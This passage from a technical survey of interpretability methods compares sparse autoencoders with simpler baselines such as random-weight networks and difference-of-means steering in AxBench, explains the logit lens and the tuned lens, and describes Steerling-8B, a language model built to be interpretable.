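The two kinds of network did differ in a way that the scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which fits the idea that these layers contain more abstract information. In random networks, most features continued to respond to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline and separately measuring how abstract the features are.

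Clustering also needs to be tested on a network with random weights. Occurrences of "awful" would probably have similar vectors there too, so K-means could still produce neat groups. Perturbed masking passed a similar test on BERT. Running LACOAT on random weights would show how many of its clusters depend on what the predictor learned.

### Simple baselines

A practical test of sparse autoencoders is whether they do anything useful that a simpler method can't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks on Google's Gemma 2 models: detecting whether a text contains a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering, which means changing the model's hidden vectors to make it bring the concept into its answers.

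The simplest competitor subtracts one average from another. It takes the hidden vectors from 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it, and computes

$$w = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-})$$

A text whose vectors have a large component along $w$ probably contains the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the hidden vectors steers the model toward it. To evaluate steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

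The difference of averages was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used them as inputs to probes, and Garg and colleagues cite it as evidence that sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat baselines.

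The comparison in *AxBench* is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders because the difference of averages starts from labelled examples of the right concept. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, and a language model names them afterwards, sometimes badly. If a user already knows which concept to look for, the difference of averages is still the better choice, since it takes less compute and works better. But the difference of averages can't suggest a concept that nobody has thought of.

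Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether poor labels were the problem. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas they say *AxBench* used one value for all. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting.

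This is good evidence that *AxBench* underestimated what the features can do. However, Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each set of posts. Their result describes a selection of strong features, and it depends on labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

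For explaining a text classifier, the comparison mostly shows that a sparse autoencoder takes more work than clustering. It may suggest concepts that clustering would miss, because one vector can have several features. But someone has to train it, name its features, check them against other seeds and random weights, and then test whether they affect the prediction. T-EBAnO needs only the last of these steps, but its candidate concepts are cruder.

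### When training improves the reading

The logit lens and the tuned lens are a rare matched pair, since they read the same vectors with and without a trained component. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies a language model's own output layer to the hidden vectors of an earlier layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Nothing has to be trained:

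$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, $W$ is the output layer and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it.

The logit lens can miss information in an earlier layer because that layer may arrange it differently from the last one. Suppose the output layer uses only the second of two numbers, but layer 6 still has its evidence for the next word in the first. The logit lens would find no evidence in the vector (4, 0), even though later layers will move the 4 to the second position, where the output layer can use it.

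The tuned lens adds a small trained map for each layer, replacing $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the output layer. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, training could produce a map that swaps the two numbers. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 and found that it predicted the final output better than the logit lens and with less bias.

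Here the untrained method was less accurate, even though it used only the model's own parts. The trained map is also easier to trust than many learned explainers because it is linear, needs no human labels and is trained to match the model's own output. Like a probe, it could still pick up information that the later layers would ignore, so it needs causal tests. Belrose and colleagues ran such tests and concluded that the map relies on features similar to those the model uses.

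MLWE has a milder version of the same problem when it adds up BERT's last four layers. If the layers arrange their information differently, the sum mixes entries with different meanings. Training a map to align the four layers might improve the groups, but the method would then need a trained component.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to train the predictor so that its explanations come from the calculation that produces the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue there that explaining an ordinary model afterwards is unreliable because its training never required the explanation to be valid. For example, a sparse feature can help rebuild a hidden vector without playing any part in the model's calculation.

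Steerling-8B has an extra module just before its output layer. The module expresses the hidden vector as a sum of directions for named concepts, plus a part for whatever the names don't cover. The output layer is linear, so each word's score is the exact sum of the contributions from these concepts and the unnamed part. In an invented example, the score for "awful" is 3.0, with 2.2 from "negative review", 0.5 from "film" and 0.3 from the unnamed part. Subtraction then gives the exact effect of removing "negative review", which lowers the score to 0.8.

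The model also learns by filling in masked words throughout its training. It should therefore respond less arbitrarily when a test hides words, like the classifiers that Hase and colleagues trained on texts with hidden words.

This approach requires a great deal of preparation. No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues extracted over 33,000 from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label passages with them. The annotator labelled more than a trillion tokens. This external resource is far larger than any word selector, but it is used before the predictor exists and isn't needed to compute explanations later.

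Madsen and colleagues found that such constraints make a model slightly worse, which is the usual objection to them, but the loss did not grow with scale. Their experiments covered a thousandfold range of computing power, and their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score came within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the company's own measurements, and it has an interest in the result, but they are evidence against the idea that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow.

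The final sum is exact, but it doesn't explain why each concept is active. The concept module holds 4% of the model's parameters, and the other layers determine each concept's strength. If "negative review" contributes 2.2 because of a politician's surname, the sum won't show that, so Madsen and colleagues also trace predictions back to input words and training examples. Another risk of joint training, as with word selectors, is that a concept's strength could carry information its name doesn't suggest.

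Like the system of Lei and colleagues, Steerling-8B also can't explain a classifier that is already in use.
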